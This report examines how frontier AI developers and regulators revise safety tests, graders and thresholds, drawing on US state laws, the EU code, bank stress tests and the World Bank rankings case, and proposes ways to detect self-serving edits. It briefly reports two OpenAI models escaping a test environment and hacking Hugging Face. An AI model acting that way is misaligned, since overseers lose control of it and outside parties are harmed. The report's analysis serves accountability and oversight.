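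Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's reviewers first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but came to think it was better than a promise the company would not keep. They argued that Anthropic could have used the old policy's escape clause instead of pausing, which would have given it a reason to claim that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. They still worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

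OpenAI's actions in August 2026 are some evidence that a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. When it rated Astra Critical in September, OpenAI called for stronger safeguards. But a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence that a company could sustain one for a year.

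OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposed shared standards instead. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each capability threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Competitor clauses would be much less necessary if every major developer accepted the same thresholds. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or what evidence a developer would need to pass it. OpenAI also expects the limits to change as confidence in safety improves, so the companies would have to agree on who could move them and when.

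## What must be published, and what the law requires

Developers have not agreed on shared thresholds, and the law does not impose any. Each large developer can set and change its own thresholds, as long as it publishes certain things. How much it must publish depends mainly on which document it edits.

### When the framework changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification". The law also sets no minimum length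 for the justification, so the sentence or two that Anthropic often gives would probably be enough.

The deadline also lets a developer apply a change before anyone outside the company has read it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If SB 53 had existed then, the company could have waited until June 13 to publish the change, about three weeks after the release.

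New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's 30-day rule almost word for word. It also lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services add publication requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, this amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level.

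Illinois also copies the 30-day rule and adds a yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, an independent auditor must have access to unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the developer has complied and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Because the audit covers the rule on material modifications, the auditor will presumably have to judge which edits were material.

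The EU has stricter rules on changes, but they are in a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show compliance in some other way. Under the code, every update to a framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. The developer must give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it internally.

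| | Start | Duty when the framework changes | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish the text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | The same | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | January 2028 | The same, plus a yearly audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
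| EU code | Enforcement of the AI Act due from August 2026 | Changelog for every update; full text to the AI Office within five business days | European Commission | None in the code itself |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for these rules to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Several violations could cost more, and a public lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

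The EU code can also require a developer to change its thresholds while a model is in use. For each main risk, a signatory must define at least one level that its model has not reached. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, which Astra has reached for cyberattacks. A signatory in that position would have to add a higher level.

### Changes that leave the framework alone

Of the seven changes that put the invented model below its threshold, only changing the threshold itself looks like an edit to the framework. The developer could halve the time limit or tighten the grader without changing the published policy.

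A company may be able to change a test's threshold without editing its safety framework. OpenAI's framework describes the High level in words, while the 80% threshold for its test of tacit biological knowledge appears in a system card. OpenAI could raise that threshold to 90% without changing the definition of High.

The state laws arguably reach further than this. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act. A written grading procedure is a documented technical protocol for assessing a risk, so replacing the grader could count as a material modification. But the law also requires developers to publish their frameworks and describe how they "approach" ten broad subjects. That sounds much more like a policy document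 than a set of grading instructions, and a developer would have a good chance of persuading a court of that.

All three states require a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, and a system card can contain them. None of the three requires the developer to disclose that it graded this model differently from the last one. Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make it easier to compare scores from successive reports but not to tell whether they came from the same test.

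Even less becomes public when a test decides whether a company may use a model internally. California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of these risk assessments, normally every three months, but exempts the summaries from public-records requests. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure rule. The request concerned security and the monitoring of serious incidents, so it would not have covered a new grader.

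The ban on misleading statements is probably the best legal tool against undisclosed changes of method. Suppose a developer publishes a chart showing a danger score of 52% for its old model and 45% for its new one, but doesn't mention that a stricter grader produced the second score. Readers would conclude that the new model is less dangerous. Under California law, the chart could be a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, much as S&P's reports misled investors by giving figures from the old formula. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer that reports both scores without comparing them would be harder to fault.

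The EU code comes closest to covering the method itself. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. It must also keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years. An official could compare the reports on two models and find the new grader. But the developer does not have to point out the change, because the changelog covers updates to one model's report, not differences from the previous model's report.

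The duty to update a report also applies mainly to bad news. A developer must update it when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For example, an update may be due if the developer discovers that its grader has been rejecting correct answers on a test of dangerous capabilities, because the model is then more capable than the report implied. This duty doesn't apply if the grader has been accepting wrong answers, since that discovery strengthens the case for safety. A developer can therefore loosen a test without triggering an update, although in most cases it must refresh the reports on its most capable models every six months.

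### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The dispute was over a new interpretation of an existing framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cyberattacks. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but applied the rating as a precaution.

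Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project argued a High cyber rating also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not seem to have these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and had explained the intended meaning in the model's safety report.

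| Reading of the framework | Safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| High cyber ability is enough | Required |
| High cyber ability and long-range autonomy | Not required, if OpenAI's judgment of the model's autonomy was right |

That judgment was uncertain. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the opinions of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had given the High rating without proof that the model was dangerous, then left out the extra safeguards without proof that the model lacked the autonomy that would have required them.

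Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the dispute was officially unresolved as of February.

If the framework always had the meaning OpenAI gave it, the company neither changed the framework nor violated it. If the old text required the safeguards, OpenAI either failed to follow its framework or changed it. The good-faith exception would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, because it covers only statements. OpenAI could argue that it had modified the framework before the release. But SB 53 requires a developer to publish both the modified framework and a justification, and OpenAI had put its explanation in a safety report. The April 2025 text was still in force when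 the company rated Astra in September.

A new interpretation should count as a material modification if a reasonable reader of the old text could have expected a different result for a model now awaiting a decision. OpenAI's interpretation meets that test. Treating it as a modification would have been very little burden to the company under SB 53, since it could have added the words about autonomy to the framework before the release and published its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as adopting a safety plan of one's choice, "changing it as needed", and not violating it or lying about it.

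This makes the law better at exposing changes than at preventing them. It also gives developers a reason to write vague rules, because they are much less likely to break a rule with several plausible meanings.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic's marked-up policy versions go further than SB 53 requires. They show readers each deleted word without the need to compare two long documents, but they don't show how any model fares under the old and new wording. Anthropic also keeps an archive of the goals it has altered in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company does not treat those goals as hard commitments, so readers need the old wording to tell whether it met a goal or rewrote it.

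Other companies' records vary. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed version numbers for the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in November 2025, but only a date for xAI's. OpenAI also adds change logs to some of its system cards. These are closer to what a reader of test results needs than version numbers are, though the log for Astra omitted the size of a correction.

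METR (2025) wrote a sample framework, based on the EU code, with sections on what should trigger a reassessment and on keeping a changelog. A developer could attach a table of old and new results to each changelog entry, like the one METR published for its time horizons.

### A model change notice

The table below shows such a notice for the invented developer, which wants to replace the grader on its 200-task test. It includes the review described earlier, in which an expert read the 22 answers the two graders disagreed on.

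| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Grader 3 replaces grader 2. The tasks, prompts, time limit, scoring rule and 50% threshold stay the same. |
| Reason | Grader 2 accepts some incomplete answers. |
| Requested by | The new model's release team, on March 3, one day after it saw the score of 52%. |
| Effect on the new model | 104 of 200 (52%) with grader 2 and 90 (45%) with grader 3. Eighteen answers change from correct to incorrect, and four change the other way. |
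| Effect on other models | The previous best model falls from 76 (38%) to 71 (35.5%). An older model scores 24 (12%) with both graders. |
| Total change since the frozen version | −7 points for the new model, all from this change. |
| Decision at stake | With grader 2, the new model needs stronger safeguards before release. With grader 3, it does not. |
| Reviewer's dissent | Fifteen of the 22 disputed answers are correct, and grader 3 rejects 11 of them. The corrected score is 101 (50.5%), which is still over the threshold. |
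| Outcome | The reviewer refused the change. Grader 2 stays in use and the stronger safeguards apply. The team may submit a repaired grader. |

Developers would probably most dislike publishing the third entry. Readers should know whether a request came before or after a bad score, though a request made the day after one does not prove bad faith. The notice can name the team but not individuals, so that people can suggest repairs without fearing public blame.

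The developer should publish the notice even when the reviewer refuses the change. Otherwise, a team could propose four graders, have three refused, and leave a public record of only one approved improvement. Publishing refusals will lead some people to propose fewer changes. For edits too small to need review, a short periodic list would be enough, ending with the total distance from the frozen version.

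A signed outcome would also have prevented the dispute at S&P over whether the criteria officer had approved the new formula, because he would have had to approve or refuse it in writing before S&P used it on the first deal. For the same reason, an AI developer should publish its notice before it uses the new method to make a decision, not up to 30 days later.

SB 53 would not clearly require any of these entries, because the framework's text has not changed. A developer could give the notices legal force by promising them in its framework, since California can fine it for failing to follow its own framework. The risk of a fine is also a reason for a cautious legal department to advise against the promise. New York's new office has the power to add publication requirements, so it could remove this disadvantage by requiring the same notice from every large developer.

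### Keeping dangerous test content secret

Nothing in that notice would help anyone build a weapon, but other notices could. In the earlier example, the developer dropped 40 tasks about one route to harm, and the model had solved 30 of them. A full explanation would name a route that experts had once taken seriously and reveal that the model solved 75% of the tasks about it. If the experts were wrong to drop the route, the notice would help an attacker. The developer should publish the number of tasks and the scores, but name the route only to the reviewer and the regulator.

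Secrecy also protects the test from leaks like those that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. A developer that published everything about a change could leak the new test and have to change it again.

The three state laws allow developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. No official has to approve a redaction before publication. Public safety is a good reason to redact a test question about a pathogen, but trade secrets are a much broader category that could include a grader's instructions or the prompts that get the best performance from a model.

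The EU code gives the regulator more information than the public. The AI Office gets the Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The developer publishes only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five is a small number for checking a grader. If 22 of 200 answers are disputed, five random samples have only about a 45% chance of including any of them. The AI Office can ask for more, but it first has to suspect that something changed.

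From 2028, the auditor in Illinois will be able to see unredacted material under security rules that the developer sets, such as a ban on taking notes or a requirement to read documents on site. These precautions are sensible for dangerous biology questions. The auditor will check whether the developer complied with the law, not whether its new grader works well. But the auditor could use the required assessment of internal controls to ask who may change a grader and where the company records the changes.

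## How regulators change their own tests and thresholds

Public bodies also have to revise their tests under pressure from those they test. A regulator doesn't make money from an easy test, but the banks it tests can sue it, and governments can withhold funds from an international agency that ranks them badly. The US Federal Reserve has argued in public for almost two years about how to change its bank stress tests, while World Bank staff changed a ranking in private. Both cases are relevant to AI because the new AI laws contain thresholds that someone will have to revise.

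### How a stress test sets a bank's capital

Each year, the Fed estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession with unemployment of at least 10%. The first such test, in 2009, showed that 10 of 19 firms needed more capital, $75 billion in all, according to Fed governor Michael Barr's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Since 2020, the results have directly affected a legal capital requirement called the stress capital buffer.

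According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), the buffer is the largest fall in a bank's capital ratio during the test's imaginary recession, plus a year of dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. The capital ratio is roughly the bank's shareholders' equity divided by its risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a hypothetical bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, and its capital ratio falls from 13% to 10.4% in the test. That fall of 2.6 points, plus 0.6 points for dividends, gives a buffer of 3.2%, or $32 billion on top of the bank's other requirements. If the Fed then adopts a risk model that projects a fall of only 2.1 points, the buffer drops to 2.7% and the bank needs $5 billion less capital, even though its loans haven't changed.

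Banks complained that their requirements changed from year to year for reasons they could not fully see. The Fed published yearly descriptions of its risk models and phased in material changes over two years, but it did not publish everything. In December 2024, trade groups sued, arguing that the Fed should propose its risk models and scenarios for public comment. The Fed promised that month to do so. Michelle Bowman, now its vice chair for supervision, supported the reform but regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

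In April 2025 the Fed proposed to average each bank's stress test results over two years. In October it published its risk models, including their equations, assumptions and rationales. It also proposed to seek public comment on the scenarios every year, and on any material change to a risk model before using the changed model.

The board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They closely follow the proposals, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 鲍's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The board will start averaging results in 2028, so that the average includes only results from risk models that have been through public comment.

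The Fed expects the changes to cut the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about 50%, which is what averaging alone would do if each year's result were independent of the last. This year's requirement would average this year's and last year's results, and next year's would average next year's and this year's. Because this year's result counts equally in both, the requirement would change by half the difference between next year's result and last year's.

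Averaging has a cost when the change in risk is real. The table shows the invented bank's buffer as the projected fall rises from 2 points to 3 and then returns to 2, with dividends still worth 0.6:

| | Projected fall | Buffer from the latest test | Buffer from the two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 (fall was 2 points in year 1) | 3 points | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Year 3 | 3 points | 3.6% | 3.6% |
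| Year 4 | 2 points | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Year 5 | 2 points | 2.6% | 2.6% |

In year 2, the bank holds $5 billion less than its latest result requires. The Levy Economics Institute objects to averaging for this reason, and adds that averaging would currently make requirements slightly stricter, because projected falls have been shrinking. A rule that used the stricter of two results would delay only reductions in requirements. Averaging would be a poor choice for tests of dangerous AI abilities, because a developer whose last model scored 30% and whose new one scores 60% would report 45%, which is below a 50% threshold.

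### The case against publishing the test

Barr cast the only vote against the reforms, and his main worry is that banks will arrange their holdings to suit a test they can read in advance. Some had already done so with much less information. In the late 2010s, they bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Investors thought such a recession very unlikely, so the contracts were cheap, and buying them cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. The contracts would have been little use in a real downturn, because they would have become too expensive to renew as the downturn began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, but a bank that has the equations can look for other assets whose risk the Fed underestimates.

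Comments can also be one-sided, because banks have an incentive to object where a risk model overstates their losses and to keep quiet where it understates them. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, called this a potential "one-way ratchet". Suppose a risk model has ten errors, five in each direction, and each changes the capital requirement by $1 billion. If the comments lead the Fed to fix only the five that overstate losses, each correction is valid, but the requirement ends up $5 billion lower than if the Fed had fixed all ten. This is the same problem as the one-sided search for faulty tasks, except that outsiders do the searching.

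Barr thought the loosening had begun before any comments arrived. The October proposals changed the risk models for credit, market and operational losses. Those changes would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed said that changes to its model of banks' revenue would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue calculation would rely on industry estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic.

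The Fed says the reforms will not materially change overall capital requirements. Both positions could be right, since an offset can hold at first and fade later. The comparison also covered only two years of tests, which is weak evidence for risk models that have to work in a recession.

Supporters argue that risk models become more accurate when more people examine them, and that banks can plan better if they understand their requirements. Senator Elizabeth Warren rejected the second argument, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide" (Banking Dive). According to GARP (2026), S&P Global thought the changes could let banks keep their capital closer to the minimum but did not expect serious damage unless the tests themselves became weaker.

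So far the evidence on public comment is modest. The Federal Reserve received only five comments on its 2026 scenarios, even though the test affects the capital of the largest US banks. In the wider reform, two provisions of the final framework came from comments, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*.

Because public comment also takes time, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided in February 2026 to keep every bank's existing buffer until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with risk models prepared after considering the comments. It ran the 2026 test mostly with the 2025 risk models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that the buffers were already outdated and that the few changes the Fed made had reduced the test's severity.

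*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the June results showed the smallest fall in banks' combined capital since 2020. New buffers would therefore probably have been lower for some banks, so the freeze erred on the safe side by luck. If the results had been worse, the same freeze would have left banks with too little capital for a year.

Barr's alternative is to separate the stress test from the capital requirement. The Fed would set buffers by a general rule and raise other capital requirements to make up the difference. It could then keep the test's details confidential and change them at any time. Turning a decisive test into background information is one of the seven ways an AI developer can get a model under the threshold, but Barr's version is defensible because other requirements replace the test. A developer could do the same by applying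 strong safeguards to every model above a certain size and using its tests only to look for surprises.

An AI regulator could publish less than the Fed does and keep its questions secret, but developers would still learn something from each disclosure. A published rule for counting refusals might be enough for a developer to work out how to train its next model.

### How China kept its place in the World Bank's rankings

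The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Governments cared about their position, and some reformed their laws to improve it. The governments that own the Bank were among those it ranked.

In 2017, a near-final draft of the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* report ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. The published report ranked it 78th, the same as the previous year. At the time, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank's board hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that the change followed pressure from the Bank's leaders.

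WilmerHale described two kinds of pressure. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, explored changing the method, such as by including data from Hong Kong in China's score. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and her adviser Simeon Djankov pressed for changes to particular data points. Staff then reviewed China's answers and raised its scores on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. China's total score rose by almost one point out of 100, which moved it up seven places because so many countries had similar scores.

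Georgieva, who by 2021 was running the International Monetary Fund, said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role and denied pressing anyone to alter the report. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the *Doing Business* team, said publicly that Georgieva had never pressured him. The IMF's board questioned both Georgieva and WilmerHale and found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and she kept her job. The World Bank ended the rankings on the day it published WilmerHale's report.

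As at S&P, the dispute about motive never fully ended. Some of the changes to China's answers may have been defensible judgment calls, but the staff were looking for points in one country's file after seeing its rank. If they had checked 20 other countries just as hard, some of those would probably have gained points too, and China might have stayed near 85th.

*Doing Business* published its questions and scoring rule, so outsiders could recalculate a rank from the data, but they could not see the draft or the reasons for changing an answer. A dated log of every edit made after the first full calculation would have shown a cluster of favorable changes to China's data. The Bank's replacement for the rankings, *Business Ready*, publishes its detailed data and the means to reproduce its scores. This helps outsiders find arithmetic errors, but it is less useful for detecting a judgment that someone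 changed before publication.

### Thresholds measured in computing power

AI laws mostly let developers set danger thresholds, but the laws themselves have to define which models they cover. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

A common way to estimate the number of operations needed to train a model is to multiply its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of word fragments in its training data, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion fragments takes about 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

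Such a threshold can loosen without anyone editing it. If training became three times as efficient every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using 3.3 × 10^24 a year later and 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. The law would then no longer cover some models as capable as those it was written to cover. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more ordinary models over the threshold, and their developers would ask legislators to raise it. The threshold can be too high for some models and too low for others at the same time, because computing power is only a rough proxy for ability.

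The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the figure when necessary to keep up with the technology. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by three more. They can block the change but not rewrite it. This process is much faster than passing a new law.

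The Commission can also correct a bad result without changing the threshold, which is quicker. It can designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, including after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines whether the Commission or the developer has to make the case. The broader amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would keep the threshold at 10^25.

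How computing is counted matters as much as the threshold itself. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission explained which computing counts toward the total, including some of the computing used to generate artificial training data. A model at 9 × 10^24 operations would cross the threshold if another 2 × 10^24 counted. The Commission can revise its guidelines without a vote in Parliament, so a future Commission could loosen or tighten the threshold considerably by changing the counting rules. A careful procedure for changing the threshold should also cover those rules.

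California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's legal definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. The legislature has to pass any change. In August 2026, OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, which would widen it without changing the 10^26 compute threshold.

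### Controls for a field that changes every month

| Control | What it does well | Where it fails | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment before a change | Forces the agency to show its reasons and lets outsiders find errors | Those who want a looser test have the most reason to comment | The Fed took 21 months from promise to adoption |
| Fixed review dates | Stop a threshold from going stale unnoticed, and nobody can choose the date to suit a result | The agency may ignore the review | Yearly in California |
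| Expert panel | Can examine secret questions and answers | Few experts, many with ties to developers | Weeks, if the panel is standing ready |
| Judicial review | Makes an agency defend its reasons to someone it does not control | Judges rarely know which test is better, and the tested parties are the likeliest to sue | Often years |

Public comment takes too long to come before every change. At the rate Anthropic published system cards in 2026, about 13 new models would come out in the 21 months that the Fed needed. US law lets agencies skip advance comment when they have good cause, and agencies often issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once and is open to comment afterward.

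A public body that tests AI models could use that order for most changes. A standing panel would check the side-by-side results and the disputed answers within two or three weeks, and publish a short opinion. The change would then take effect, but it would lapse after six months unless the agency took comments and confirmed it. If the agency found in March that leaked answers had spoiled a cyber test, it could have a replacement in use by April and comments in by July, and would have to decide by October whether to keep the replacement. If the agency had to take comments first, the spoiled test might still be in force in October.

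Regulators should make tests harder to loosen than to tighten, for the same reasons developers should. The agency could tighten a test on the panel's advice alone but wait for comments before loosening one. It would also need to address Barr's ratchet. One fairly cheap remedy is to pay a second team to search only for places where the test understates danger, since developers will search unpaid for places where it overstates danger.

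Fixed review dates suit the parts of the system that change slowly, such as the definition of a covered model. A yearly review is probably enough for a computing threshold if an agency can designate dangerous models below it between reviews. It would help if inaction had a consequence. For example, California's legislature could let the department's recommendation take effect after 90 days unless lawmakers voted it down, much as the EU does with the Commission's amendments.

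Courts are best kept for disputes about procedure, which a lawsuit can help resolve even without a ruling. When the banks and the Fed jointly asked to pause the stress-test lawsuit, the Fed committed to publishing its risk models and proposing a comment process by a set date, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025). But the banks could point to a higher capital requirement as an obvious injury. A member of the public who thinks an AI test has become too lenient would struggle to show a comparable injury before anything went wrong. A legislature that wants courts to hear complaints about lenient tests as well as strict ones would have to give someone, such as a state attorney general or a public advocate, the right to sue when a test is loosened.

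## Detecting changes made to get a better result

Anyone who accuses a developer of loosening a test for its own benefit will need evidence. Investigators at S&P had emails and sworn testimony but still disagreed about the motive. Economists who study banks have instead looked for patterns across thousands of risk estimates, which can reveal a bias that no single estimate would show.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

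From 2007, German banks could use their own risk models to set the capital they hold against loans. A bank estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks. The 45 that chose to use their own models made about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the risk models one portfolio at a time, over several years. Meanwhile, the same bank had some loans for which its estimate determined the capital requirement and others for which its estimate had no effect on capital. The figures for 2008 to 2012 are:

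| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The borrowers in the two columns might differ, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. Estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. If the banks had used actual default rates instead, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans.

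The banks charged higher interest on the loans they had described as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than they had said. Supervisors did not see the interest rates. The researchers had to work them out from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's chance of default. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared 15 banks' estimates on 14,870 such loans with the median estimate for each loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point by which their capital ratio was lower. A given bank's estimates also tended to be lower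 when it had less capital, so a permanently relaxed attitude to risk can't be the whole explanation.

This method shows only how banks differ from each other, so if all 15 were too optimistic, the median would be too. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 2014 draft put the possible change in a typical loan's risk-weighted assets at 33%, while Santos's slides on the study give a maximum of 20%. The published version, Plosser and Santos (2018), *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, keeps the main finding about banks with little capital.

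*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) looked at trading instead of lending. It used 497 quarterly reports of value-at-risk from 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe. At 99% confidence, a bank's losses should exceed its value-at-risk on one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. This holds however much risk the bank takes, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher value-at-risk. The banks' losses exceeded it an average of 0.54 times a quarter, close to the expected number, but the average rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

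A bank had 1.17 more of these breaches in the quarter after its equity had fallen by one standard deviation. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor risk model nor a general market shock explains the result. A risk model that got worse as the bank lost money could still explain part of it.

To address this, they used a rule under which a bank's fifth breach in a year brings extra scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge. A bank that already expects to reach five breaches has less reason to be careful. Such banks had an average of 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks that could still expect to stay below five. But only 24 of the 445 observations were in the group just over that threshold, and banks with many past breaches may simply have worse risk models. I'd put more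 weight on the finding about equity.

### What later and rival studies add

The closest parallel to changing a test method is in a study by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, who collected data on how banks calculate value-at-risk. A bank can choose its simulation method, the period over which it measures losses and how many years of history it uses. Banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Sizova, using a larger data set than Begley and colleagues, also found that banks under-report risk.

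Banks' risk estimates can also differ for honest reasons. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave very different default estimates for the same loans, but that only a few were consistently above or below the median. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute such differences partly to the banks' risk models and private information, as well as to their incentives. One low estimate is therefore very weak evidence of manipulation, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation when a bank's estimates are low mainly where low estimates save the bank money.

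### Re-testing the same model

AI developers have few later outcomes to compare with their predictions, but an outsider can re-test the same model. If the outsider gets a higher score, that doesn't by itself suggest manipulation, because a test setup can understate a model's performance even when the testers have nothing to gain from it. This happened when CORE-Bench's maintainers tested Opus 4.5.

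The German study suggests a better comparison. An outsider could re-test a model both on the tests that decide its safeguards and on those that are for information only, with these invented results:

| | Developer's score | Outside score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that decide safeguards | 47% | 55% | 8 points |
| Tests for information only | 61% | 63% | 2 points |

If the outsider were just better at elicitation, both gaps should be similar. The extra 6 points could still have an innocent explanation, such as the deciding tests depending more on good software tools. Repeating the comparison on models far from any threshold would help test this explanation, because better tools should help there too.

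What a developer tells people who would suffer from an underestimate of its model's abilities is the AI equivalent of the banks' interest rates. If a company reports that its AI cannot replace junior researchers but plans its hiring as if it can, an auditor should ask why. Statements to investors are useful for the same reason. For example, Anthropic announced in a prospectus that a threshold had been crossed, one day after publishing a more reassuring system card.

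### Counting the direction and timing of edits

An AI developer is under most pressure to change its tests or thresholds when a result is over a threshold and a release is waiting, just as a bank is under most pressure when it is short of capital. An outsider can check whether the developer's edits at such times differ from its other edits.

Suppose a developer's log contains 24 edits in a year, eight of them within 14 days after a result over the line:

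| | Loosening | Tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Within 14 days after a result over the line | 7 | 1 |
| At other times | 6 | 10 |

Seven of the eight edits made soon after a bad result (88%) loosened a test or threshold, compared with six of the other 16 (38%). If the timing of an edit were unrelated to its direction, at least seven of the 13 loosening edits would fall in that group of eight about 2.7% of the time. That is enough to justify examining the files, but not to accuse anyone.

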